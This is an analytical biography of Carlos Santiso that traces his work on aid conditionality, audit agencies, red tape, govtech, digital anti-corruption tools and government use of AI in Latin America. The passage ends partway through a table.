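# Carlos Santiso: a career in development banking, public governance and AI in government

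## Education and early work on democracy, aid and public finance, 1995–2011

Carlos Santiso is a French and Spanish specialist in public governance who ran governance teams at three development banks and then headed the division of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) that works on digital, innovative and open government. For most of his career he worked on why public institutions fall short of their legal duties and what outsiders can do about it with money or advice. He came to governments' use of AI late, through this work.

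A development bank is a publicly owned bank that lends to governments, and often advises them, to support economic and social development. The World Bank is the best known, and Africa, Asia and Latin America have regional ones. Some loans pay for a particular project, such as a tax agency's new computer system. Others go into the government's general budget, and the bank releases the money as the government adopts reforms agreed in advance. The OECD collects data on how governments work, compares them and advises them, but does not lend.

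In aid work, "governance" means how a state makes decisions, spends money, delivers services and answers for its actions. The World Bank brought the word into use in 1989, in a report that blamed Africa's economic troubles on a crisis of governance. Most donors gave the subject little attention until the mid-1990s, according to Brookings' *Aid effectiveness and governance*. State capacity is narrower, meaning a government's practical ability to carry out its policies. A state can gain capacity and still govern badly. Santiso gives the example of Peru's tax agency, which development banks helped to modernise in the early 1990s but which President Alberto Fujimori had turned to his own purposes by the end of the decade.

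### Studies and first posts

Santiso took a master's degree in public policy at the Institut d'Etudes Politiques in Paris in 1993 and another in international economic policy at Columbia University in 1995, according to Salzburg Global's *Carlos Santiso*. His doctorate in comparative political economy, from Johns Hopkins University, came only in 2006, well into his working life. (The OECD's *Carlos Santiso* describes both master's degrees as public policy.)

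His first job, in 1995–96, was as an adviser in the French prime minister's office. From 1996 to 2000 he worked in Stockholm for the International Institute for Democracy and Electoral Assistance (International IDEA), an intergovernmental organisation that helps countries with elections, constitutions and other democratic institutions. One World Economic Forum profile, *Carlos Santiso*, lists him there as a senior operations officer, while another lists him as a senior program officer. Neither lists anything between 2000 and 2002. A paper he wrote ahead of the June 2002 G8 summit places him at Johns Hopkins' school of international studies in Washington, so he was probably there for at least part of that time.

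### The argument against conditional aid

Santiso's writing from those years is about conditionality, the practice of lending to governments in return for promised reforms. Lenders had long set conditions on economic policy, and in the 1990s they began setting them for courts, civil services and anti-corruption bodies as well.

In *Good governance and aid effectiveness*, Santiso (2001) argued that the World Bank could not improve governance by attaching conditions to its loans. The Bank's charter forbids it to take politics into account, so its staff treated governance as a matter of sound management and left aside whether a government was democratic. Santiso thought management could not be separated from politics, because reforming the courts or the budget changes who holds power. He also thought conditions weakened the democratic institutions on which good governance depends, because parliament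 and voters lose their say when a lender negotiates policy with the finance ministry. He wanted donors to agree on objectives with the recipient government and then hand over control.

Three years later, in *Development Finance, Governance and Conditionality*, Santiso (2004) used the International Monetary Fund's own figures to show how far the practice had spread. Between 1989 and 1999, the share of Fund programmes with structural conditions (conditions on institutions, beyond the usual budget and monetary targets) rose from 60 to 100 percent, and the average number of these conditions per programme rose from 3 to 12. The Fund's 1997 programme with Indonesia had 81 conditions, 48 of them on governance.

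Lenders seldom enforced the conditions on their loans. Cancelling a loan can destabilise the borrower, development banks reward their staff for lending, and supervision was often too weak to establish whether a government had complied. Judicial reform in Peru was one of the exceptions. After Fujimori shut down Congress in 1992, the government set out to create an independent judicial council with support from development banks. The government and Congress then stripped the council of its powers, its members resigned in protest, and in 1998 the World Bank cancelled a loan of US$22.5 million. The Bank later acknowledged that it had misjudged Fujimori.

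The case fits the argument well, but it is only one case, and most of Santiso's other evidence comes from other people's evaluations. The article shows that many programmes failed where politics was against them. It doesn't compare these results with those of similar countries that borrowed without such conditions, so it cannot show how much the conditions themselves mattered. A later statistical study, *World Bank Policy Lending and the Quality of Public Sector Governance*, attempted a closer test, using data on aid-receiving countries over many years. It found that the World Bank's public-sector conditions were associated with better public management over most of the observed range, but that the effect turned negative beyond 80 conditions. This supports Santiso's complaint about overload and counts against his broader claim that conditions are the wrong instrument. However, the study measured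 quality with the World Bank's own country ratings, which grade administration and cover little of the democratic side of governance, Santiso's main concern.

Santiso was less settled on what should replace conditionality. His 2002 G8 paper, *Governance Conditionality and the Reform of Multilateral Development Finance*, favoured a version of selectivity, under which donors give more to countries that already govern well. It proposed rewarding good performance after the fact, within a "pact for good governance" that the recipient country would own. By 2004 he was listing objections to selectivity. Nobody had a reliable measure of governance across countries, most countries fell somewhere in the middle, and donors had often cut aid to those that improved. The most serious objection was that the poorest countries tend to have the weakest institutions, and selectivity has nothing to offer them.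 The 2002 paper had already raised this difficulty, which also counts against the rewards it proposed.

Santiso's remaining recommendations were more modest. He argued that advisers should lay out the options with their risks and costs, and leave the choice to the country's democratic process. Reforms should be few and within the existing bureaucracy's capacity, an approach for which he borrowed the political scientist Merilee Grindle's phrase "good-enough governance".

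### Parliaments and the budget

In 2002 Santiso joined the Department for International Development (DFID), then Britain's aid ministry, as a governance adviser. He worked for it in Lima and Glasgow until 2007. By the end of 2006 his title also covered public finance, according to his byline in *Curbing corruption and improving fiscal governance* (Santiso, 2006). He continued to publish under his own name. In a long paper from 2004, which he finished as a visiting fellow at Chile's national audit office, he states that the views are his own and not those of the institutions he worked for.

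That paper, Santiso, in *Budget Institutions and Fiscal Responsibility*, asks whether parliaments can play a real part in the budget without wrecking fiscal discipline. Santiso (2006), in *Legislatures and Budget Oversight in Latin America*, covers the same ground more briefly. (The year comes from the IDEAS database; the OECD lists the article in volume 4, issue 2 of its budgeting journal, an issue from 2004.)

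Economists had a strong case for keeping parliaments out of budgeting. Under what they call the "common pool" problem, each legislator gains from spending in the home district while taxpayers everywhere share the cost, so the legislature as a whole will spend too much. Alberto Alesina, Ernesto Stein and others had found that Latin American countries ran smaller deficits where the rules gave the finance ministry firm control of the budget. Santiso accepted this finding but worried about what a government does with a budget that nobody checks after the vote.

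Peru's presidents issued 748 urgency decrees between January 1994 and March 2001. Of these, 27 percent amended the budget directly, and another 41 percent clearly affected public finances. In 2001 the first change to the year's budget came on 13 January. Parliament also had little time to learn from past budgets, because it received the reports on the previous year's accounts by 15 November and had to pass the next year's budget by 30 November. Santiso had studied the country more closely in *Politics of Budgeting in Peru* (Santiso and García Belgrano, 2004).

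Formal powers explained only part of parliaments' weakness in budgeting. In all seventeen countries Santiso compared, only the executive could draft the budget. In six, including Chile and Peru, its proposal became law if parliament failed to vote in time. But Mexico's parliament had wide powers on paper and hardly used them for seventy years, usually changing the president's budget by less than 0.1 percent. In 1997 the ruling party lost its majority in the lower house. Within a year the house had its own budget office, and a reform of government auditing followed. Santiso concluded from this that legislators need a political reason to scrutinize the budget before technical help is useful to them, and that an opposition has the strongest reason.

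He proposed that governments continue to dominate the drafting and execution of the budget, while parliaments focus on monitoring how the money was spent and judging the results.

Mexico's experience does not fit that division well. Once its deputies had a motive to use their powers, they also used them to raise the budget, by 1.66 percent in 2001 and 3.73 percent in 2002, as the common-pool economists would have predicted. Santiso conceded that the effect of oversight on fiscal results was still hard to discern. In some countries, the balance of power has changed little since then. A recent OECD review of Chile, for example, still describes the formal budget powers of its Congress as limited.

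He held development banks partly responsible. *IDB lending to budget oversight institutions* (Santiso, 2004) examined loans from the Inter-American Development Bank, which he joined in 2011. By his count in the 2004 conditionality article, the bank had approved seven loans to parliaments in a decade, worth about US$45 million, and most of the money went on staff, buildings and computers. It usually designed its loans to parliaments separately from its loans to auditors, although the two institutions need each other. He suspected that the banks had the order wrong and that auditors needed real independence first, because they would then build their own technical skills, whereas skills without independence would go unused.

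### Why audit agencies fail

Audit agencies, the public bodies that check the government's accounts from outside the ministries, became his main subject. In *Improving Fiscal Governance and Curbing Corruption*, Santiso (2006) asked what makes these agencies effective. He scored ten Latin American countries from 0 to 1 on the agency's independence from the executive, the credibility of its findings, the timeliness of its reports and the enforcement of its recommendations, and took the plain average of the four as the overall score. He could also compare scores within each of the three models of agency.

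| Model | How it works | Overall scores, 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | A panel of judges with quasi-judicial powers | Brazil 0.63, El Salvador 0.40 |
| Board | A panel that decides jointly, without judicial powers | Nicaragua 0.42, Argentina 0.28 |
| Single auditor-general | One head, often serving the legislature | Colombia 0.61, Chile 0.59, Costa Rica 0.49, Mexico 0.36, Peru 0.32, Ecuador 0.28 |

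Countries with a single auditor-general score across almost the whole range, so the choice of model explains very little of the variation in scores. The component scores are more informative than the total. The ten countries averaged 0.68 on independence but 0.11 on timeliness, and even a fairly independent auditor is of little use to a parliament if the reports arrive years late.

Santiso also compared the scores with other measures of government. He reported a strong correlation with control of corruption and civil-service quality, and almost no direct link to deficits and other fiscal results. "Strong" is a generous description, since differences in audit scores correspond to about a third of the variation in corruption control and just under half of that in civil-service quality, across ten countries at most. He noted that correlation is not causation, and plausibly well-run states simply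 have better auditors.

The argument relies more on the case studies, which he carried out in Argentina, Brazil and Chile between 2003 and 2005. Argentina's court of accounts could block government decisions in advance, and in the early 1990s it challenged several privatisations. In 1993 President Carlos Menem replaced it with a board of seven auditors who examined spending only afterwards and reported to the legislature. Although the design was modern, politicians filtered the findings, first inside the agency and then in the legislature, and the auditors had little influence for most of the decade. Brazil kept the court it had created in 1891, reformed it gradually, and ranked first in the index. Santiso concluded that copying a foreign model overnight tends to fail, and that an auditor can be no stronger than the parliament and courts that have to act on its reports. The second lesson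 leads to what he called a paradox of independence, since the agency must stand apart from government yet depends on close working relations with other branches of the state.

### Tunis and the book on auditing

In 2007 Santiso moved to Tunis as sector manager for governance at the African Development Bank and led its work in that field until 2011. The biographies don't mention any particular programme from those years. In 2004 he had listed the bank among the lenders that resisted a political approach to governance, and he now had to work within those limits.

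Santiso's *The Political Economy of Government Auditing* (2009) came out while he was at the African Development Bank. It develops the argument of the 2006 article and gives each of the three country studies a chapter. The publisher's page has warm endorsements, including one from Donald Kaberuka, then the bank's president.

Andy Wynne wrote an outside review on the blog of a professional body for public financial managers. Wynne (2009), in *The Political Economy of Government Auditing*, praised the analysis of how auditors and parliaments depend on each other, and noted that the arrangement needs politicians to act selflessly, which is hard to achieve in many countries. His reservation was that the three South American cases leave out the complications of French-speaking Africa, where many states have both a court of accounts and a general inspectorate. The inspectorate is sometimes a tool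 of the president, and neither body may have much to do with parliament. English-speaking Africa had problems too. In a 2001 survey by the region's association of audit agencies, only 5 percent of members thought they had adequate independence. In Botswana, Lesotho and Zimbabwe, the auditor-general's report went first to the minister of finance, who passed it on to parliament.

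## The Inter-American Development Bank, 2011–2018: from state institutions to services for citizens

Santiso joined the Inter-American Development Bank in Washington in 2011, seven years after criticising its loans to parliaments and auditors. According to the World Economic Forum, he first managed the Institutional Capacity of the State Division and later led the Innovation for Citizen Services Division. He stayed until the summer of 2018, according to the bank's biography of him.

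The two divisions were probably one unit that changed its name. The bank's catalogue lists Roseth, Reyes and Santiso's *Wait No More* (2018) under the old name, but the book itself uses the new one in Santiso's title. The OECD's biography of Roberto de Michele, a later chief, uses both names for a single post. None of these sources gives a reason for the change, but the new name matches the book's main idea that governments should design services around the people who use them.

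For example, the bank backed projects in Peru and Jamaica. Peru required its ministries and agencies to justify each administrative procedure to a commission, and any rule not submitted within three years would lapse. It also banned officials from asking people for documents that the state already held in a public registry. Jamaica had no universal identity document at the end of 2017, so a passport applicant might need a birth certificate, a driver's licence and a voter card. The national insurance system employed 42 people mainly to check such papers and type in the details. The bank lent Jamaica money to create a single identity document.

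### Policing, violence against women and public investment

*Doing good with data* (Hunt, 2020), an interview with Santiso about his career, describes three more projects. In Honduras, Santiso worked on a project that lowered homicide rates by using data to direct the police and hold them to account. He also oversaw the use of data analysis to prevent crime, particularly violence against women. Colombia led the third project, a website where the public can follow the progress of government investments.

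The first two rest on Santiso's account. The interview gives no figures or dates for Honduras and no comparison with places that policed in the usual way, so it is unclear how much of the fall in killings was due to the project. It also doesn't name a country for the work on violence against women.

The Colombian website is probably the tool that the bank calls InvestmentMap, whose code is now open for reuse, according to the division's blog. Santiso told Hunt that many countries had copied it, and that Costa Rica and Paraguay were using it to track pandemic spending. That is good evidence that governments wanted the tool, but little evidence of its effect on corruption. Santiso had found in his earlier research on auditing that reports change little unless parliaments and courts act on them, and the same is presumably true of a website.

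### The centre of government

The centre of government is the group of offices that work directly for a president, prime minister or governor. They set priorities, get ministries to work together and check that promised results arrive. *Governing to Deliver* (Alessandro, Lafuente and Santiso, 2014) sets out a framework for what these offices should do and reviews how they performed across Latin America and the Caribbean. It includes case studies of Chile's national government and the Brazilian state of Pernambuco, followed by recommendations. Santiso's division was responsible for the book.

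The book came out as interest in the subject was growing in the region. According to *Mapping the center of government in Latin America and the Caribbean* (2021), that interest followed a joint effort by the bank and the OECD.

Many governments tried the idea in the form of a delivery unit, a small team close to the head of government that tracks a few priorities and steps in when one falls behind. *Do Delivery Units Deliver*, by Lafuente and González, reviewed such units in 14 governments between 2007 and 2018. It found that the units had improved management where institutions were weak, and had contributed to results that citizens could feel, but only under certain preconditions. This is encouraging, but the review was not independent, since the bank published it and Lafuente had co-written the 2014 book. Lafuente and Alessandro returned to the subject in a later book for the bank, *The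 Center of Government, Revisited* (Shostak, Alessandro and colleagues), which Santiso did not co-write.

The work is slightly at odds with Santiso's earlier writing. In Peru he had seen a president use a capable tax agency for his own purposes, and a president could presumably use a strong presidential office the same way.

### Measuring red tape

Santiso edited *Wait No More* with Benjamin Roseth and Angela Reyes, who both worked in his division. He wrote none of its chapters, but the bank's catalogue lists him as an author of the separate executive summary. The book is about government transactions, its term for errands such as renewing an identity card, registering a property or paying a fine.

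Most of the figures come from the 2017 Latinobarómetro, a regional opinion poll in which more than 20,200 people in 18 countries were asked six questions on the subject. Five were about the person's most recent transaction in the past year: what it was, whether they did it in person or online, how often they had to deal with the office, how many hours it took in all, and how satisfied they were. The bank also surveyed the heads of digital government in 25 countries and 24 managers of civil registries and tax offices. In a third survey, it questioned about 1,000 people who had taken one of its online courses, nearly all of them graduates who used the internet every day.

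The average transaction took 5.4 hours, including travel and waiting. The average was 11.3 hours in Bolivia and 2.2 in Chile. About half of all transactions took a single interaction with the office, but a quarter took three or more. Forty percent of transactions were for identity papers or civil registration, which people often need only because another office asks for them. In the previous year, 42 percent of people with a university education had completed a transaction, compared with 16 percent of people with no schooling. Roseth and colleagues think that poorer people find it harder to take time off work and pay for the trips, and so miss out on services meant for them, though the researchers had no direct evidence of people giving up.

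The averages are rough, partly because people had to remember and add up hours from as much as a year before. The researchers also dropped answers above about 16 hours per contact, roughly 7 percent of the total, to keep a few extreme answers from distorting the results, so the real average may be higher. The categories are broad, and one country's "real estate" transactions may be quite different from another's. But the gap between Chile and Bolivia remains when the comparison covers only identity and registration papers obtained in person.

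A different method gives much larger numbers. Medeiros and colleagues (2016), whose work the book draws on, interviewed 30 people who had registered a property in Bolivia and found that it took an average of 318 hours. The poll's regional average for real-estate transactions was just under 10 hours. Bolivia is slow, but not slow enough to explain the gap, so the two methods probably measured different things. The poll is better for comparing countries than for finding out how long a particular transaction takes.

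### Costs, bribes and the 74 percent

The Mexican government spent US$9.10 to handle a transaction at a counter and US$0.45 to handle one online. The gap was even wider in Britain, Norway and Australia. Roseth and colleagues multiplied the Mexican counter cost by about 360 million transactions a year and estimated a total of nearly US$3.3 billion, equal to 23 percent of federal spending on education. The US$9.10 figure came from only nine transactions, so the total is a guess at the scale of the problem. The savings would also come late, because a government has to pay for the new systems first and saves on the old ones only once it can close counters or move staff.

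The best-known bribery figure in the book comes from Transparency International, an anti-corruption organisation, rather than from the book's own surveys. Transparency International found that 29 percent of Latin Americans had paid a bribe for a public service in the past year. In *Here's How to Exit Latin America's Maze of Corruption*, published in Americas Quarterly, Santiso and Roseth explain more precisely that the figure covers people who had used at least one of six services, including the police and the courts. Some of those bribes had nothing to do with paperwork. The figure for identity documents, which is closer to the book's subject, was 17 percent.

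Moving a service online gives clerks fewer chances to take bribes, but only if the website works. In India, Bhatia and colleagues (2009) found that some online services cut the rate of bribery from 30 percent to below 1 percent. Others made almost no difference because the computers failed and people went back to the office to pay someone to speed things up.

The bank led its press release, *Digitization of transactional public services would reduce red tape and corruption*, with the claim that online transactions take 74 percent less time than those in person. This repeats a mistake in the book. The figure comes from a regression on the natural logarithm of the time taken, in which the coefficient for fully online transactions is −0.742. Roseth and colleagues read that directly as a percentage, which works only for small coefficients. Raising *e* to the power of −0.742 gives 0.476, so a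 fully online transaction took about 48 percent as long as one in person, a saving of 52 percent. Partly online transactions saved about 23 percent.

Halving the time would still be a large gain, but the estimate is based on a few hundred people at most, because only 3.7 percent had done their latest transaction entirely online. Those people may also have had simpler transactions. Even among the graduates in the bank's third survey, 40 percent had failed in their latest attempt to do something online, most often because the website didn't work properly.

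### Simplify first, then digitise

Simplifying a transaction means asking less of people. Digitising it means moving it onto a screen, and a government can do that without dropping a single requirement. Enrolment in Bolivia's national health fund, which about 130,000 people go through each year, shows the difference. Interviews with 30 of them gave these averages:

| Part of the process | Burden on the applicant |
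|---|---|
| Formal demands | 5 requirements, 12 steps |
| Trips | 13 |
| Time | 34.7 hours, worth 1,259 bolivianos at the applicants' average wage |
| Transport | 39 bolivianos |
| Photocopies | 131 bolivianos |
| Total cost | 1,429 bolivianos (US$207), or 86 percent of a monthly minimum wage |

Suppose the fund put its form online and changed nothing else. Applicants would make fewer trips and might not need the photocopies. But fares and photocopies come to only 12 percent of the cost, and most of the rest is time. The longest step is the pre-employment medical examinations, at 9.2 hours, and applicants would still have to sit through those and then upload the results. If the fund instead decided that it could do without the examinations, it would save people more than a quarter of the time, even with a paper form. It could also get information that other public bodies already hold directly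 from them, which needs connected databases but no website for the applicant at all. (Whether the examinations serve a good medical purpose is a separate question, and one that somebody would have to answer before scrapping them.)

Paraguay had already found that a single point of entry is not enough. It combined the forms of six public bodies for people starting a business, but starting one still took 14 steps, 11 documents and about 60 days.

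Roseth and colleagues therefore recommend that governments first find out what people go through to complete transactions, then abolish every transaction they can, redesign those that remain, and only then work on getting people to use the online versions. They also recommend that governments keep investing in counters and the staff behind them, because about 90 percent of transactions in the region still took place in person. But of the 25 governments surveyed, 12 either did not know how often they redesigned a transaction before putting it online, or did so only sometimes or rarely.

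In their article for Americas Quarterly, Santiso and Roseth list digitalisation first and simplification second. They warn that digitising is not enough and do not say which strand of reform should come first, so the difference from the book may be only one of presentation. Still, a minister who read only the article could easily make the mistake of digitising before simplifying.

Abolishing requirements is hard partly because many people believe in them. Eighty percent of managers of registries and tax offices thought that requirements were necessary to prevent fraud, compared with 19 percent of digital-government directors. In seven countries, 62 percent of the public also thought that some transactions had to be complicated to stop people getting benefits they weren't entitled to. This belief may be why 70 percent of people in the regional poll were satisfied with their latest transaction.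 Satisfaction fell as transactions took longer, but 42 percent of those who had spent ten hours or more were still satisfied. The book suggests asking extra questions only of risky applicants, or checking afterwards instead. Portugal did the latter in 2013, when it replaced many business licences with a simple notification, backed by tougher inspections and penalties.

The book also has a chapter on how Estonia, Chile, Mexico and Uruguay carried out their reforms. All four had strong support from the top of government and a lead agency with the money and authority to push other ministries. This fits Santiso's earlier view that technical help is of little use until politicians have a reason to want it. But the researchers picked these countries because they had done well and did not look for countries that had the same arrangements and failed, so they could not tell which arrangements mattered.

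Even the successful countries had trouble with incentives. Uruguay's were inexpensive and lighthearted. When a public body put the first stage of a transaction online, one of its staff blew a small bugle, with a bigger bugle for completing the whole transaction. Chile paid its civil servants bonuses for meeting targets, including one for the number of transactions they had digitised. Some agencies responded by splitting a single transaction into several so they could count each step as a success.

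## CAF, 2018–2022: technology start-ups, corruption and the first work on AI

Santiso moved to Bogotá in September 2018 to run the governance work of CAF, the Development Bank of Latin America. CAF stands for Corporación Andina de Fomento, and the bank had only Andean members until Mexico joined in 1990. It has operated since 1970 and by March 2019 had financed projects worth more than US$175 billion, according to CAF (2019).

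He set up a small directorate for "digital innovation of the state", with specialists in Argentina, Brazil, Colombia and Mexico. It had three lines of work: digital government and public innovation, better regulation and simpler procedures, and transparency and public integrity. It advised governments, commissioned studies and helped arrange related loans. (A later president of CAF dated the directorate to 2019, possibly because Santiso did not present its strategy publicly until March of that year.) The work on procedures continued his work at the Inter-American Development Bank, and the work on integrity built on his research on auditors, while his interest in start-ups was newer.

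### Why start-ups struggle to sell to governments

Govtech means new technology firms that build products for public administrations, and the policies that help governments buy from them. *The govtech Latin America needs* (Santiso, 2019), which Project Syndicate published in February 2019, gave several examples from the region. MuniDigital, in Argentina, collects data that municipalities use to manage their services, and Linte, in Brazil, sells software that automates documents. The article put the world market for this technology at more than US$400 billion a year. Large companies dominated it, and Santiso thought smaller ones would bring competition and pay closer attention to users.

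The obstacle is mostly time and money. A start-up has to pay for a bid, go through a long sales process, deliver to a risk-averse office, and then wait for payment. Venture capital funds could cover the gap, but most are American and they tend to avoid firms with public-sector clients because such firms take longer to become competitive. Many start-ups fail before revenue arrives, in what investors call the "valley of death", and Santiso told Hunt in 2020 that trying to work with the public sector can kill a start-up.

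He proposed changes at each stage. Governments should lower the barriers to bidding and shorten the sales process, and they could give weight to innovation when choosing a supplier, as Colombia and Spain were trying to do. They should also pay on time, and Chile had just passed a law setting a firm 30-day deadline for paying small and medium-sized suppliers. Finally, they should put public money into young firms that need investors willing to wait three to five years. His models for this were Britain's GovTech Catalyst fund and a similar programme in Israel.

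The payment deadline is the easiest of these to defend, because it helps any small supplier and doesn't require officials to guess which technology will succeed. Public investment is harder to defend, because a government that owns part of a start-up and also buys from it has a reason to keep buying, even if the product is poor. The article doesn't discuss this risk, which is surprising from someone who had spent years studying auditors. It also doesn't give results for any of the firms it names.

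### The GovTech Index and the limits of the market

In June 2020 CAF published the first Ibero-American GovTech Index, developed with Oxford Insights, a British consultancy. According to CAF (2020), the index measures the extent to which public bodies use digital solutions and the maturity of the start-ups that serve them. It covers Latin America, Spain and Portugal. Spain and Portugal led the ranking, followed by Chile, Brazil, Mexico, Uruguay and Colombia.

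The index indicates where such firms are likely to do well, but it can't show whether governments that buy from start-ups get better services. The two top-ranked countries are also the richest in the comparison, so wealth may explain part of the result. CAF also had a stake in the subject because it was promoting the sector it measured. A companion volume, CAF and IE PublicTech Lab's *Govtech y el futuro del gobierno*, is qualitative. Santiso coordinated it with Idoia Ortiz de Artiñano, who directed the lab at IE, a university in Spain.

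The pandemic gave the work some urgency. CAF launched an emergency investment fund, and Santiso named two firms as prime candidates for such funding. One, in Mexico, used blockchain, a shared record that is hard to alter, to track government transfers. The other, in Argentina, helped municipalities monitor coronavirus cases.

Even so, he told Hunt in July 2020 that the market "isn't mature enough yet". Nine months later, in *Ibero-America Backs GovTech Startups*, Santiso and Zapata (2021) described it as booming. Both descriptions may have been accurate, since a small market can grow quickly and still have few firms that can handle a large public contract.

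He also cautioned that reform plans often require more than governments can deliver, and said that tax revenue is below 20 percent of GDP in many African and Latin American countries. Many governments hire people on short contracts instead of building a permanent staff, and municipalities are usually weaker than ministries. He advised being ambitious, but not too ambitious, which is close to the "good-enough governance" he had recommended in 2004.

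This is a particular problem for govtech, because a ministry without permanent specialists will find it hard to judge a start-up's product, or to keep it running if the firm closes. Santiso reached the same conclusion in 2022, writing that governments had outsourced too much of their technical expertise. He warned that they risked overspending and becoming dependent on their suppliers, and said they needed more in-house experts to make good use of govtech.

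### Digital tools against corruption

Santiso had also begun to write about technology as a remedy for corruption. In a February 2019 article for Apolitical, a website for public servants, he wrote that new technology and large datasets could reveal, prevent and even predict corruption. The difficulty was political, because somebody had to decide who owned and controlled the data. He developed the argument in *Digitalisation as an anticorruption strategy* (2021) and in a United Nations working paper, *Trust with integrity* (2022). The fullest version is *Govtech against corruption*, published in the journal *Data & Policy* in November 2022.

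The starting point is the economist Robert Klitgaard's description of corruption as monopoly plus discretion minus accountability. An official can demand a bribe when people have nowhere else to go, the official can decide the case either way, and nobody checks. Digital systems mainly affect the last two conditions. Software that applies the same rule to everyone leaves an official less to decide, and published records make checking easier. The monopoly usually remains, since citizens still can't get an identity card anywhere else.

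Santiso describes three ways this can happen. Governments can publish usable data on contracts, budgets and officials' assets, so outsiders can follow the money. Auditors, tax agencies and procurement offices can search the data for suspicious patterns. And governments can automate their services, so people no longer have to meet an official who might ask for a bribe.

The best evidence is for automation, especially of payments. In a randomised trial in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, Muralidharan and colleagues found that a biometric payment system cut the share of money lost from a rural employment scheme from 30.7 to 18.5 percent. Nigeria removed more than 43,000 non-existent workers from the public payroll after a biometric audit in 2011, saving US$60 million. But another study in India found that digital reform reduced losses from a public works scheme without necessarily improving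 its results.

Most of the figures for the search tools describe activity. Brazil's internal audit office developed a machine-learning system called Alice, which looks for irregularities in bidding documents, and used it to monitor contracts worth US$600 million in 2018 and 2019. Santiso gives no figure for what it saved. In Colombia, the audit office's platform, Océano, compares contracts with company registries. It showed that a limited number of bidders held 27 percent of some seven million large contracts. This could be a sign of rigged bidding or of a shortage of capable suppliers, and an investigator would have to find out which.

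Tax agencies come closer to showing results. Britain's Connect system cost about £80 million and brought in an estimated £3 billion in extra tax between 2008 and 2014. Mexico's tax authority identified 1,200 fraudulent companies within three months of starting to use an AI tool. However, these systems mostly catch taxpayers who cheat the state, and reveal less about officials who take bribes.

There is less evidence on publishing data. An evaluation of a Colombian platform that tracks spending from mining royalties found that it made public investment projects more efficient and cheaper to monitor. Santiso had worked on the same kind of website at his previous bank, so the evaluation is better support than he gave in the interview, but it supports a gain in efficiency rather than a fall in corruption.

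All these tools also need good data. Santiso told Hunt that officials often type records into Excel by hand and make many mistakes, and that cleaning up the data is tedious but essential. The Open Data Charter, an international initiative for publishing government data, lists 30 datasets that matter for fighting corruption. Santiso judged these datasets uneven and incomplete at best.

### What the correlation leaves out

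Countries with more digital government tend to have less corruption, but, as with Santiso's audit scores, this may be because well-run states do better on both. The World Bank's *Enhancing Government Effectiveness and Transparency* also warns that other factors may contribute to this link. Santiso himself calls the question of causality unsettled and the evidence on impact largely anecdotal.

A tool can also work at first and then lose its effect as people adapt. Ukraine made its electronic procurement platform, ProZorro, compulsory for public bodies in 2016, and it saved an estimated US$1.9 billion in its first two years. But when the state audit office chose 35 risk indicators to trigger closer inspection, dishonest bidders learned to avoid them. Elsewhere, companies have moved their corruption to stages with less scrutiny, such as renegotiation after a contract is signed. Electronic procurement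 can therefore attract more bidders and reduce prices while the largest corruption schemes continue, and studies of its effect on large-scale corruption are inconclusive.

Adam and Fazekas (2021), in *Are emerging technologies helping win the fight against corruption*, reviewed the research and concluded that digital tools do not reduce corruption automatically. The effect depends on how well a tool suits local conditions, including whether people support the technology and have the skills to use it. They also noted that technology creates new opportunities for corruption, for instance through cryptocurrencies or the misuse of central databases. Santiso's conclusions are much the same as theirs, and differ mainly in how hopeful they are.

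His most distinctive claim is that digital reform can work well against corruption partly because nobody has to present it as an anti-corruption measure. Ministers can introduce an online service to save time and money, and so meet less resistance than they would with an open campaign against bribery. He adds that this makes digital reform a better investment than investigation and prosecution.

That claim holds better for some kinds of corruption than for others. An online form removes the chance to demand a small bribe at a counter, and no prosecutor is needed. But somebody has to investigate a suspicious contract, and a court may have to punish those responsible. Santiso writes that the tools depend on people who use them to enforce accountability, as his earlier research on auditors would suggest. Digital services also mostly deal with small, frequent bribes. The larger sums are in areas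 such as procurement and customs, where those who profit from the old system are likely to notice a reform.

### How AI entered the work

In his writing at CAF, Santiso first presented AI as one technology among several. In *It's make or break time for govtech investments*, written after a govtech summit in Paris in November 2019, he named AI and data analytics as ways to improve services, get better value for money and curb corruption. During the pandemic, he described ROSA, a virtual assistant that Panama's government offered on WhatsApp, in *The Urgency to Strengthen our Digital Resilience* (Santiso, 2020). ROSA used AI to assess people's circumstances and refer them to doctors in a virtual office, who could send an ambulance. By 2022 most of his examples were of software that helps auditors and tax inspectors decide where to look.

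CAF was meanwhile producing its own studies of AI in government, meaning public bodies' use of AI in their own work. In July 2020, *Uso responsable de la inteligencia artificial en el sector público* (Mejía Jaramillo and Torres Páez, 2020) drew on the AI strategies of 28 countries and sorted government uses into services for citizens, policymaking, and internal management. María Isabel Mejía Jaramillo was a senior executive in Santiso's directorate.

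In September 2021, CAF published a longer regional report, *Experiencia* (2021), with case studies and chapters by experts on responsible use, data, public employment and Colombia's AI policy. According to CAF (2021), its main conclusions were that governments needed policies based on ethical principles, rules for data and algorithms, and a trained workforce. Microsoft and the telecoms company Telefónica were partners in the launch, although Santiso had complained that big technology companies made it hard for start-ups to win public contracts.

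In *Agilidad e inteligencia artificial para transformar el Estado*, Mejía Jaramillo (2022) reviewed the case studies and what each would require. Software can identify pupils at risk of leaving school, for example, but needs long-term political support. Courts can automate routine tasks, but have to modernise their procedures, train their staff and overcome resistance to change. *Wait No More* similarly recommends simplifying a procedure before putting it online.

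CAF then published shorter papers based on the 2021 report. The first, *Impacto potencial del uso de la inteligencia artificial en el empleo público* (Cruz Alemán, 2022), is about how AI might affect public employment. *Conceptos fundamentales y uso responsable de la inteligencia artificial* (Vélez, Gómez Santamaría and Osorio Sanabria, 2022) covers basic concepts and responsible use at greater length. CAF's catalogue doesn't list Santiso as an author of any of these AI publications, so they are better evidence of his directorate's priorities than of his personal views.

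### The 2022 report with the OECD

The largest of these projects was OECD/CAF's *The Strategic and Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector*, published in March 2022. It reviews how national governments in Latin America and the Caribbean were using AI and how ready they were to use more of it. Jamie Berryhill and Ricardo Zapata drafted it at the OECD. The acknowledgements thank Santiso, as a CAF director, and three of his colleagues for guidance and contributions.

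Work began in the summer of 2020. The researchers interviewed senior officials and practitioners, surveyed each country's digital government agency, and did their own research. They then gave every government two chances to comment on the findings and supply more information. They looked at whether each government had a trustworthy approach to AI, the leadership and coordination to carry it out, and the necessary data, money, skills and equipment.

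Seven countries had a national AI strategy or were preparing one: Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay. All seven addressed the government's own use of AI, and most set measurable goals. But most lacked timetables, funding arrangements and ways to monitor progress. Overall readiness varied widely:

| Countries | Assessment by OECD/CAF |
|---|---|
| Colombia, Uruguay | Regional leaders, with well-considered strategies at least partly in place |
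| Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Peru | Leadership on several issues and strong commitment, but less mature |
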